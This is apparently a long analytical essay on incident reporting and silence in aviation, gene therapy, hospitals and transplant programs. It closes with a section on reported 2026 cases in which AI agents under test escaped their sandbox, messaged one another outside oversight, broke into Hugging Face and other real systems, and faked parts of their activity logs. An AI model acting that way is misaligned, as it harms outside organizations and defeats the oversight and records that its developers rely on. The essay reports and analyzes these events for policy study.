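Incident reporting in the Netherlands fell after prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 event known as the Delta incident. A court fined two and acquitted one, and an appeal court then found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. CANSO, an association of air traffic control organizations, describes the effect on its Dutch member, LVNL, in its *Safety Evolution Guide* from around 2020. Reports of incidents caused by air traffic control fell from 45 in 2000 to 36 in 2001 and 26 in 2002, then rose to 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

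According to the guide, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents during this period and cooperated less with investigations. If so, the count understates the loss, because the missing reports were the awkward ones. Some officials advised controllers who didn't want to risk prosecution to find another job.

The recovery is harder to explain than the fall. Dutch law did not protect people who report incidents until 2006, two years after the count had returned to its old level. LVNL and the airline KLM had been lobbying officials and members of parliament, and LVNL had gone to the press, so controllers may have seen that somebody was defending them. They may also just have noticed that no more trials followed. Or the number of real incidents may have fallen and risen again, since the figures are small and nobody has published an independent count to compare them with. On this evidence,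 a single trial can frighten people who were not on trial themselves, but the fear may fade without a change in the law.

The fear seems out of proportion to the risk. In the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the Global Aviation Information Network's guide for aviation organizations, the psychologist James Reason wrote that organizations that had worked out how to separate culpable from blameless actions judged only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. The fear may persist because people remember a colleague's conviction more easily than a percentage.

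The Dutch now try to make such judgments more predictable. Four times a year, the prosecutor and the aviation industry meet the Aviation Incidents Bureau, which decides whether to refer cases to the prosecutor. They discuss specific cases, including borderline ones. LVNL also tells the prosecutor directly about any serious event. Prosecutors have instructions to act only on accidents, near-accidents, serious danger and systematic violations, and only where there was intent or gross negligence. They may use a report as evidence against other people, but not against the person who wrote it. LVNL now analyzes about 2,000 reports a year and makes 10 to 15 recommendations from them. The 2,000 can't be compared with the 45 reports of 2004, which covered only incidents caused by air traffic control.

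Legal protection doesn't guarantee reports either. In a student thesis at Lund University, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains from European airlines about reporting under the EU's rules. The captains generally liked the idea of a just culture, but the thesis concludes that it has not yet reached its potential to increase reporting and that airlines should explain it better. The interviews suggest that some pilots stay silent because they have only a vague idea of how the rules protect them, rather than out of fear, though 13 interviews can't show how common this is.

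### When radar does the reporting

All the counts so far depend on someone choosing to report. American air traffic control offers a partial check, because computers can search radar records for aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow. The FAA first introduced protected reporting for its controllers and then expanded its use of automatic detection. Its count of separation errors rose from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,895 in 2011 and 4,394 in 2012.

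The FAA attributed the last of these increases mainly to new ways of reporting rather than greater danger, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. Two government auditors, the GAO and the Transportation Department's inspector general, were not fully convinced, because errors had also increased at centers with computerized reporting.

The auditors reasoned that when a center switches from staff reports to automatic detection, its error count will jump even if the controllers work exactly as well as before. A center that has used automatic detection for years has no such switch to raise its count, and its controllers' new candor should make little difference because the computer was already catching the errors. If the count rises there too, more aircraft are probably getting too close. Some of the national increase was therefore likely to be real, although heavier traffic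 or stricter review of what the computers flagged could also have contributed.

The same objection applies to the 54 percent increase between 2009 and 2011. It came as protected reporting spread and before automatic detection had its biggest effect, but the actual number of errors may have been rising too. If so, protection explains only part of the increase, and the totals don't show how much.

The FAA offered two reassurances, but neither settles the question. It noted that high-risk incidents had become a smaller percentage of the total, which would happen whenever a new system picked up thousands of minor cases, whether or not the number of serious ones had changed. It also said that more than 99 percent of the 133 million takeoffs and landings that controllers handle each year go completely according to procedure (Aviation Today, 2013), which would still be true if controllers made a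 million errors a year. J. David Grizzle, who ran the FAA's air traffic organization, said the agency had gone "from counting errors to identifying and mitigating safety risk." This may well be a better way to run a safety program, but it makes one year harder to compare with the next.

Switzerland's aviation authority, FOCA, had a similar problem in 2024, when it again recorded more cases of aircraft flying too close together. It put the rise down to more reports from Zurich's controllers and to a new category for small aircraft that follow too closely behind large ones and risk hitting their turbulence. But the number also rose excluding the new category.

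Automatic detection may also make people more willing to report. A controller who knows that the computer will flag an error has little to gain from silence and can get protection by reporting it. A higher s should have this effect. A rise in voluntary reports after the arrival of radar detection therefore does not measure how much controllers trust the promise of protection.

A complete record doesn't help if nobody studies it. After the collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, investigators found that the FAA already had data on many close calls there. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that anyone who had been paying attention "would have seen this," according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made* (2025). As of March, FAA officials had not explained who in the agency had seen the data or whether it had led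 anyone to discuss changes.

### An industry that nobody wanted to close

The American and Dutch cases are reasonably good evidence that people report less when reporting can lead to the loss of their license or a court case. But the threat in those cases was to individual pilots and controllers, not to a whole program. A pilot who admitted to a near miss in 1972 might have lost a license, but the airline would have kept flying, and no one would have proposed halting air travel for ten years.

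Danish operators and NASA worried about bad publicity and lost sales, which are more serious than damage to one person's career but less serious than losing a whole program. If that worry was enough to halve the number of reports in Denmark, a developer who expects to lose a program might be even more guarded. But it might not be, because it also has more to lose if a hidden fault later kills somebody. Evidence from aviation can't settle this, because no aviation authority has had to persuade an airline that an honest report would not lead to a ban on flying.

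## What medicine shows about silence and its other causes

Gene therapy in the 1990s was much closer to the position Fahey described than aviation was. The field was young, had no approved product in the United States, and depended on investors and federal permission. Many people were already uneasy about altering human genes. A developer could reasonably worry that one death would stop everyone's work.

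In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a disabled virus to carry a gene into patients with a rare liver disorder. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked a group of advisers to review its oversight of gene transfer trials. Their report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), describes his death as presumably the first in ten years of trials to be caused by the treatment itself.

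### The late reports

NIH's guidelines required investigators to report any serious adverse event "immediately" to NIH, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and their local review boards. In November 1999 the Washington Post revealed that scientists and drug companies had not told NIH about six deaths in the previous 19 months, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. NIH then pressed researchers to comply. By February 2000 it had 691 reports of serious adverse events, 652 of them new to the agency, according to California Healthline. Researchers had reported the other 39, fewer than 6 percent, on time. The magazine Distillations says the cases came from the seven years before Gelsinger's death.

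Most trials enrolled people with severe diseases, many of whom would have become sicker or died anyway, so the total doesn't mean that gene therapy harmed 691 people. But many of the late reports gave no cause of death, so nobody could rule out the treatment. NIH wanted all the reports because a pattern across many small trials might reveal a danger that no single trial could.

### A confidential agency and a public one

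The law generally barred the FDA from publishing what companies submitted as proprietary, whereas NIH considered these reports public. The FDA could stop a trial, which NIH could not do. Researchers therefore had more reason to avoid reporting to the FDA if they mainly feared a shutdown, and to NIH if they mainly feared publicity.

Fear of publicity may explain some of the missing reports. In November 1999 the FDA announced that it would notify NIH when it received reports of serious adverse events, which suggests that it had been receiving some that NIH had not. A federal notice quoted in Relias Media's *NIH* said that some investigators and sponsors had begun to label adverse events confidential, which kept NIH's advisory committee from reviewing them. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentions an investigator who asked NIH to treat a reported death as confidential.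 Some researchers also admitted that disclosing deaths, even unrelated ones, could "shake investor confidence in a gene therapy company." They had little reason to invent a motive that made them look bad, so their admission is good evidence that some reports were withheld out of fear for a company.

Other researchers said they thought their duty to report to NIH had ended in 1996, when the agency lost its power to approve experiments. Some may have been honestly confused, but this was a convenient excuse, because every approval letter stated the duty plainly. NIH's advisers, who date the change to 1997, thought it had made the committee's recommendations seem unimportant to researchers. Some of the advisers also thought that having to report to two agencies confused people. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 652 late reports each reason explains.

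The FDA was also missing information about the Pennsylvania trial. California Healthline reported that December that events earlier in the trial should have halted it, but nobody alerted the agency. James Wilson, who led the research, first told the Post that no other participant had suffered adverse effects, and later acknowledged one of two cases of liver damage. The missing reports were warnings that came before a death, and they should have gone to the body that could stop the trial, which makes the case very close to a developer hiding a near miss from its sponsor. But the researchers may have misjudged how serious the events were rather than hidden them, and the missing reports alone don't show which happened.

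### How long gene therapy was set back

According to Distillations, the FDA suspended human research at Wilson's institute in January 2000, and the University of Pennsylvania eventually shut the program down. The university paid the government $514,000, and in 2005 Wilson agreed to five years of restrictions on his human research. As with Cruise, the authorities were responding both to an accident and to what the developer had failed to tell them, so the closure doesn't show what would have happened to a candid program.

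The rest of the field slowed but carried on. In May 2000, eight months after Gelsinger's death, the FDA still had 206 active applications for gene therapy research. A child in another trial developed leukemia in 2002, and a second child in the same trial received a similar diagnosis the next year, according to The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*. The children had an inherited immune disorder for which NIH's advisers had singled out gene therapy as promising two years earlier.

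In December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a treatment for a form of blindness. That delay is within Fahey's range of 10 to 20 years, and this time something really bad had happened. But Gelsinger's death probably accounts for only part of the delay. The leukemia cases would have caused one on their own, and researchers still needed safer ways to deliver genes and keep them working, which NIH's advisers expected to take many years in any case.

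After the scandal, people still disagreed about how much researchers should have to report. NIH's committee proposed banning trade secrets from the reports so that all of them could be public. Even some members of the group that drafted the proposed standards resisted them, according to Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld. In December 2000, NIH proposed requiring reports only of unexpected events that might be linked to the treatment, according to the industry association BIO. This would have prevented many irrelevant reports, but it would also have let investigators decide whether a death might be linked to their own product, when nobody knew much about what such products could do.

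### Harm that hospital staff didn't think to report

Hospitals are a useful contrast because few expect to close over one patient's injury. If their staff also leave most harm unreported, then something other than fear of cancellation can cause widespread silence.

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has measured this twice by comparing patients' records with what hospitals had captured in their own incident reporting systems. For the first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), it drew a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Nurses and coders screened the records for signs of possible harm, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases that were flagged. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not always through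 an error. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured each event.

| | First study (2012) | Second study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left the hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harmful events found in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
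| Missed by the hospital | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| What counted as capturing an event | An incident reporting system had it | An incident reporting system or other surveillance had it |

Severity made little difference to reporting in the first study. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four in which patients on blood-thinning drugs bled to death.

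Administrators thought staff had not seen nearly three-quarters of the missed events, or 62 percent of all events, as reportable. Often nobody had made a visible error, or the harm was a known side effect or was so common that it seemed normal. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. Administrators at 34 hospitals said in interviews that they wanted to hear about any harm, but none of these hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

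The other missed events, 25 percent of the total, were of kinds that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed somebody else would file the report. Even if fear explained all of these cases, it would account for less than a third of the missing reports.

That limit depends on the administrators' explanations, which they gave about two years after the events. They did not cite fear as a reason, but a nurse who feared blame might not have told an administrator. The inspector general also warned that some hospitals might have withheld reports from the study because they worried about confidentiality and liability. So fear could have affected the answers as well as the original reporting.

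The large apparent improvement in the second study doesn't show that hospital staff had become more willing to speak up, because the comparison is unfair. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often captured events through reviews of medical records (54 percent) or live monitoring of patients (40 percent), and neither method requires anyone to admit a mistake. The inspector general described the results as similar to those of a decade earlier.

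The reasons for not reporting had changed little. Staff hadn't considered 46 percent of the missed events harmful, and they found another 20 percent hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Only 8 percent were events that hospitals said their systems should have caught. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, several hospitals asked for reports only when an event caused serious injury or death, a rule that would not require staff to report near misses.

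Both studies looked for events that had harmed somebody. Near misses are even easier to overlook, because the patient is fine and the record may not mention them, so the reporting gap is probably wider for near misses.

### When the hospital itself has to report

Nurses filed most of the staff reports in the first study, and they filed them with their own employer. A hospital reporting to the government is more like a developer reporting to its sponsor. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined the 94 events that hospitals had captured in the second study. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events to outside authorities, but they had reported only five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths.

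The hospitals had recorded these events, so staff had noticed them. Maxwell thinks confusion over the criteria was a likely reason they went unreported. For example, one hospital didn't report a bowel infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the infection had developed more than three days after admission. This may have been an honest mistake, but it also suited the hospital, because it placed responsibility for the infection elsewhere.

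Some omissions are harder to blame on confusion. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of the falls that seriously injured their Medicare residents and put them in the hospital. A broken hip is hard to mistake for routine care. Medicare uses these reports in public ratings of nursing homes, so a home that leaves out a fall looks safer. Careless paperwork could produce the same gap, but staff in the 2012 hospital study had reported every fall when only their own hospital would see the report. The two studies covered different institutions, so the comparison suggests that outside exposure discourages reporting but is not a fair test of it.

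### A legal privilege for hospitals

Congress tried to remove one reason for silence, the fear of lawsuits, with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital can send reports and analyses of incidents to a patient safety organization, a private or public body that studies them and suggests improvements. Insurers and regulators cannot run one. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) explains that lawyers generally cannot obtain this material for a lawsuit. This protection does not cover the patient's medical record or bills, so an injured patient can still use them as evidence.

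Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The dose appears in the medical record, which the patient's lawyer can demand. The hospital then writes an analysis for its patient safety organization and concludes that two drugs had nearly identical labels. The lawyer generally can't get that analysis, but the organization can warn its other hospitals about the labels.

More than half of acute care hospitals worked with such an organization by 2019, and 80 percent of those hospitals told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the organization's feedback had helped prevent further events. The act was also meant to support learning across the country through a national network of databases, but this has mostly failed. Of 44 organizations that reported working with hospitals, only 3 sent data to the network in 2022. The network received about 200,000 reports that year, while one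 organization alone collects about 500,000.

One reason is that hospitals as organizations are afraid. Some doubt that the network is confidential and think HHS will punish them for the events they share. HHS agencies can't see material that identifies a hospital, because a contractor removes the identifying details first. The FAA's own reporting program met the same distrust in 1975. Hospitals do have some reason to be cautious. State inspectors have asked to see protected material, and courts have refused to protect records that state rules already required, according to Mitchell Williams' *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a law firm's guide.

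The network accepts data in only one format, which about half of the organizations don't use, and hospitals get little useful analysis in return. Even an organization with no fear of reporting might decide that taking part wasn't worthwhile.

Patient advocates told the inspector general that some hospitals may misuse the privilege by reporting an event just to keep it from the family. It is unclear how often, if ever, this happens. Little research has examined whether the program has made patients safer nationally. Medicare patients suffered harm at about the same rate in 2018 (25 percent) as in 2008 (27 percent), though changes in method make the two figures hard to compare. A legal privilege also can't lead to a report of an event that nobody recognized, and most hospitals in the second harm study worked with a patient safety organization but still failed to capture about half the harm.

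### Near misses that look like successes

Psychological experiments suggest why people might fail to recognize near misses in particular. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, described two of their experiments in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a Harvard Business Review article they wrote with a colleague.

In one study, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager named Chris, who was in charge of building an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft could still send data because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost.

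Chris's decisions were the same in all three versions. Participants rated Chris's decision-making and leadership about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss. They treated the near miss as a success, even though the flaw had appeared and only luck had saved the craft.

In the other experiment, students drove a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely and would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38 percent risk of disaster. Half also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

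The students who drove on may have had a sensible reason. If each storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover would survive three storms only about 22 percent of the time, so several escapes are some reason to suspect the true risk is lower. But the same reasoning makes people more comfortable with a hazard each time it doesn't hurt them, and after a few escapes they can start to see a twitching gun turret as a harmless quirk.

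A manager who sincerely regards a near miss as a success sees nothing to report, so promising immunity or continued funding would not lead them to report it. Lists of reportable events and automatic logs should work better, because they don't rely on anyone feeling alarmed.

Fear can also contribute to misjudgment, which makes both the experiments and the hospital studies harder to interpret. The experiments show that people can misjudge a near miss without being afraid, since participants had no stake in Chris's spacecraft. But someone whose program is at risk has an extra reason to decide that an event was minor, and would then sincerely tell a researcher that it hadn't seemed worth reporting. Some of the silence that people attribute to not recognizing an event may therefore have begun with fear.

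### When the threat of closure changes who gets treated

American transplant programs faced an explicit threat of closure. From 2007, federal rules let Medicare withdraw its approval from a program if too many patients died, or lost the new organ, within a year of surgery. Few programs could survive without Medicare's payments. A national registry calculated how many of these deaths and organ losses to expect, given the condition of each program's patients and donated organs. Medicare flagged a program if its total exceeded the expected number by both more than 3 and more than 50%, and if the excess was unlikely to be due to chance.

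A program with 10 expected failures would have been flagged at about 16 actual failures. Loss of approval was uncommon, because a flagged program could plead special circumstances or sign an agreement to improve. Even so, the threat was much more definite than any Foster-Miller faced over SWORDS.

A transplant program can't easily hide a death, because it has to report on every recipient and the registry can check other death records. In terms of the earlier comparison, s is close to 1, so hiding a failure would gain the program very little. The program can still reduce its risk before surgery by turning away patients who are likely to do badly and organs that are likely to fail.

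There is fairly good evidence that programs became more cautious. Schold and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume in the United States*, compared 46 kidney programs that had received poor evaluations with 157 that had not. The poorly rated programs performed about 22 fewer transplants on average than before, while the others performed about 8 more. Some of this decline may have been good for patients, if weak programs did fewer operations while they fixed their problems, or if patients went elsewhere. Dolgin and colleagues (2016) found in *Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity* that liver transplant programs removed more patients from the waiting list as too sick after the rules took effect.

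The evidence on discarded organs is weaker. The share of recovered kidneys that nobody transplanted rose from about 5 percent in 1988 to about 19 percent in 2009, according to Stewart and colleagues (2017) in *Diagnosing the Decades-Long Rise in the Deceased Donor Kidney Discard Rate in the United States*. Much of this rise reflected older and sicker donors, and most of it came before the 2007 rules, so the rules can't have been its main cause. They may still have made programs warier of imperfect kidneys.

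Programs may also have overestimated the danger. Because the registry adjusts for risk, a program that accepts a poor kidney is allowed more failures. Snyder and colleagues (2016) found in *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality Reports* that programs using more high-risk kidneys were not more likely to get poor ratings. Surgeons might reasonably reply that the adjustment misses things they can see in a patient. But if the study is right, some patients lost the chance of a transplant because programs feared an unlikely penalty.

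This gives sponsors a different reason to be careful with threats of closure. Compulsory records can make silence pointless, but developers may then avoid work that could produce a bad record, as the weapons managers did when they put off difficult tests. Sponsors sometimes want developers to avoid risk, but in transplantation avoiding it could be deadly, because a patient whom every program turns down may die on the waiting list. The 2007 survival rule did not count that death against a program.

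Medicare eased the rule in May 2016. It would flag a program only if failures exceeded the expected number by 85 percent, rather than 50, so the program with 10 expected failures could have 18 without being flagged. In September 2019 Medicare dropped the survival requirement for programs seeking to renew their approval, partly because it had discouraged them from using imperfect organs and treating riskier patients. New programs still had to meet the requirement, and the national transplant network kept reviewing survival at all programs, so they still had to answer for poor results.

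## What AI companies disclose and what follows

Unlike transplant programs, AI companies have no duty to report most of their failures. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and datasets. The next month, a state official told California legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most details about the hack came from OpenAI and outside investigators it chose to let in.

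### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful AI models, called frontier models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

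Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The definition includes one kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out that behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives this exception as one reason OpenAI didn't have to report the hack. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI was testing its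 models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. Some of the AI agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The state may have decided that the risk of catastrophe wasn't high enough.

SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, according to its text as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting in 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary. The reporting rules offer companies no immunity, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the law, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

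New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time. They have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, Governor Kathy Hochul's office said when she signed the act in December 2025. Legislators had passed a version that counted some near misses as incidents, such as a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of disaster, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

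The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident is one that has led to harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses mostly don't count. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, sets the reporting deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, signatories must also look for incidents in the press and in research papers, and give users a way to report them.

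| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
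| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Mostly not covered |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, though officials may share reports within government | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Immunity for the company | None | None |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher |

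Congress has not passed a law that overrides state laws. SB 53 lets companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, if California approves one. In late September 2026, heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that relies on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

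California is moving toward stricter rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, Ziosi et al. urged California in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) to make sure that companies tell the government enough about serious incidents. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would widen incident reporting and let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency.

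Those two changes could work against each other. If the wider reporting included near misses, a developer would have to report them to a government that could shut down its model because of them. Pilots didn't trust the FAA with their reports in 1975 even though it offered them immunity, and California has not proposed any immunity. An emergency power that covers only dangers still under way would discourage reporting less, because a developer could report a fault it had already contained without risking a shutdown.

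### What companies published before the hack

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for each leading company's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information on one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had emergency plans and could withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. But such plans don't commit a company to telling outsiders what went wrong.

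These companies published a good deal about misuse by other people. The institute lists eight OpenAI reports between February 2024 and October 2025 on hackers, propagandists and others who had exploited OpenAI's models. Anthropic and Google published similar material. Such reports help defenders and make the company look vigilant. A report that a company's own model broke out of a test makes the company look much worse, and nothing in the institute's survey suggests that the companies had a routine for publishing reports of that kind.

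Chinese developers already had to report to their government, though on different matters. Rules from 2023 require them to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it also had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and had run at least one live emergency drill in the past year.

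### How the Hugging Face hack became public

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI deliberately reduced their usual safeguards and ran them as agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. In its first statement, OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

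Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and left one another messages, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who decided the test could continue |
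| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, then repaired the system and resumed testing | Security leaders, who didn't know about the agents' message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, though not whose model was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its own test to the intrusion | OpenAI |
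| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents getting around their restrictions. Those early escapes were near misses as far as the team knew, and neither SB 53 nor the European rules clearly required OpenAI to report them. The warning didn't reach the right people even within OpenAI. The company now says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

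OpenAI's account is closer to the hospital studies, in which staff often failed to see an event as reportable, than to the A-12, whose managers knew the bad news and withheld it. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI hid the May escapes to protect a model or a training run, but outsiders haven't been able to check this properly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission, but only from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when.

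OpenAI's July 21 announcement is weak evidence of candor, because the company was unlikely to keep its role secret. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. In the earlier comparison, s (the risk of staying silent) was therefore high.

A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have forced that disclosure, so it is better evidence that the company will report an escape voluntarily. However, OpenAI published it on the day it realized its models had attacked Hugging Face, which complicates that inference.

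The faked logs are a problem for anyone who hopes that automatic records will reveal what companies don't report. Unlike a robotaxi's camera, which can't alter its own footage, an AI agent with enough access to a computer can change the record of what it did there. Investigators would need logs that the agents can't access, ideally on a separate system.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

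Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong because Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment had misunderstood each other. In most of the runs, Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. One older model continued even after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest model stopped when it realized this.

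The earliest of the three intrusions dated from April. Anthropic had found all of them by July 24, told its testing partner and began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, neither Anthropic nor the organizations had noticed the intrusions at the time.

This case is the best evidence in the AI record against the idea that companies hide failures to protect their programs. The victims suspected nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for a long time. It notified them instead, and after that it would have been much harder to keep the story from the public.

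Anthropic may also have risked less by disclosing its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed first. Anthropic listed several ways in which its own incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's, including that Claude had used an open path to the internet instead of breaking out. A company that discloses second can make such comparisons and is less likely to become the only target of public anger.

Anthropic didn't report its incidents before the review because it hadn't noticed them, so a promise of immunity would have made no difference. OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to search its records. Within weeks, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures, nine days apart, didn't establish an industry pattern.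 That was fair at the time, but by November the governor's office was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

### What has happened to the companies since

OpenAI imposed the costliest known consequences so far on itself. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. It shut down the research model mainly responsible for the hack and delayed the release of another, Astra. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI described "significant cost and delays to frontier research." It has since released Astra models to the public.

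American officials have mostly asked for information. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded key records but got little.

In October the European Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), from the incident-tracking website Bot Mutiny, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing'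 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these events, because the act exempts research and the hacks happened during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the law reaches models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

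Fines could reach $300 million for each $10 billion in a company's yearly sales. Nobody seems to have fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the hacks yet, and an investigation may end without a penalty.

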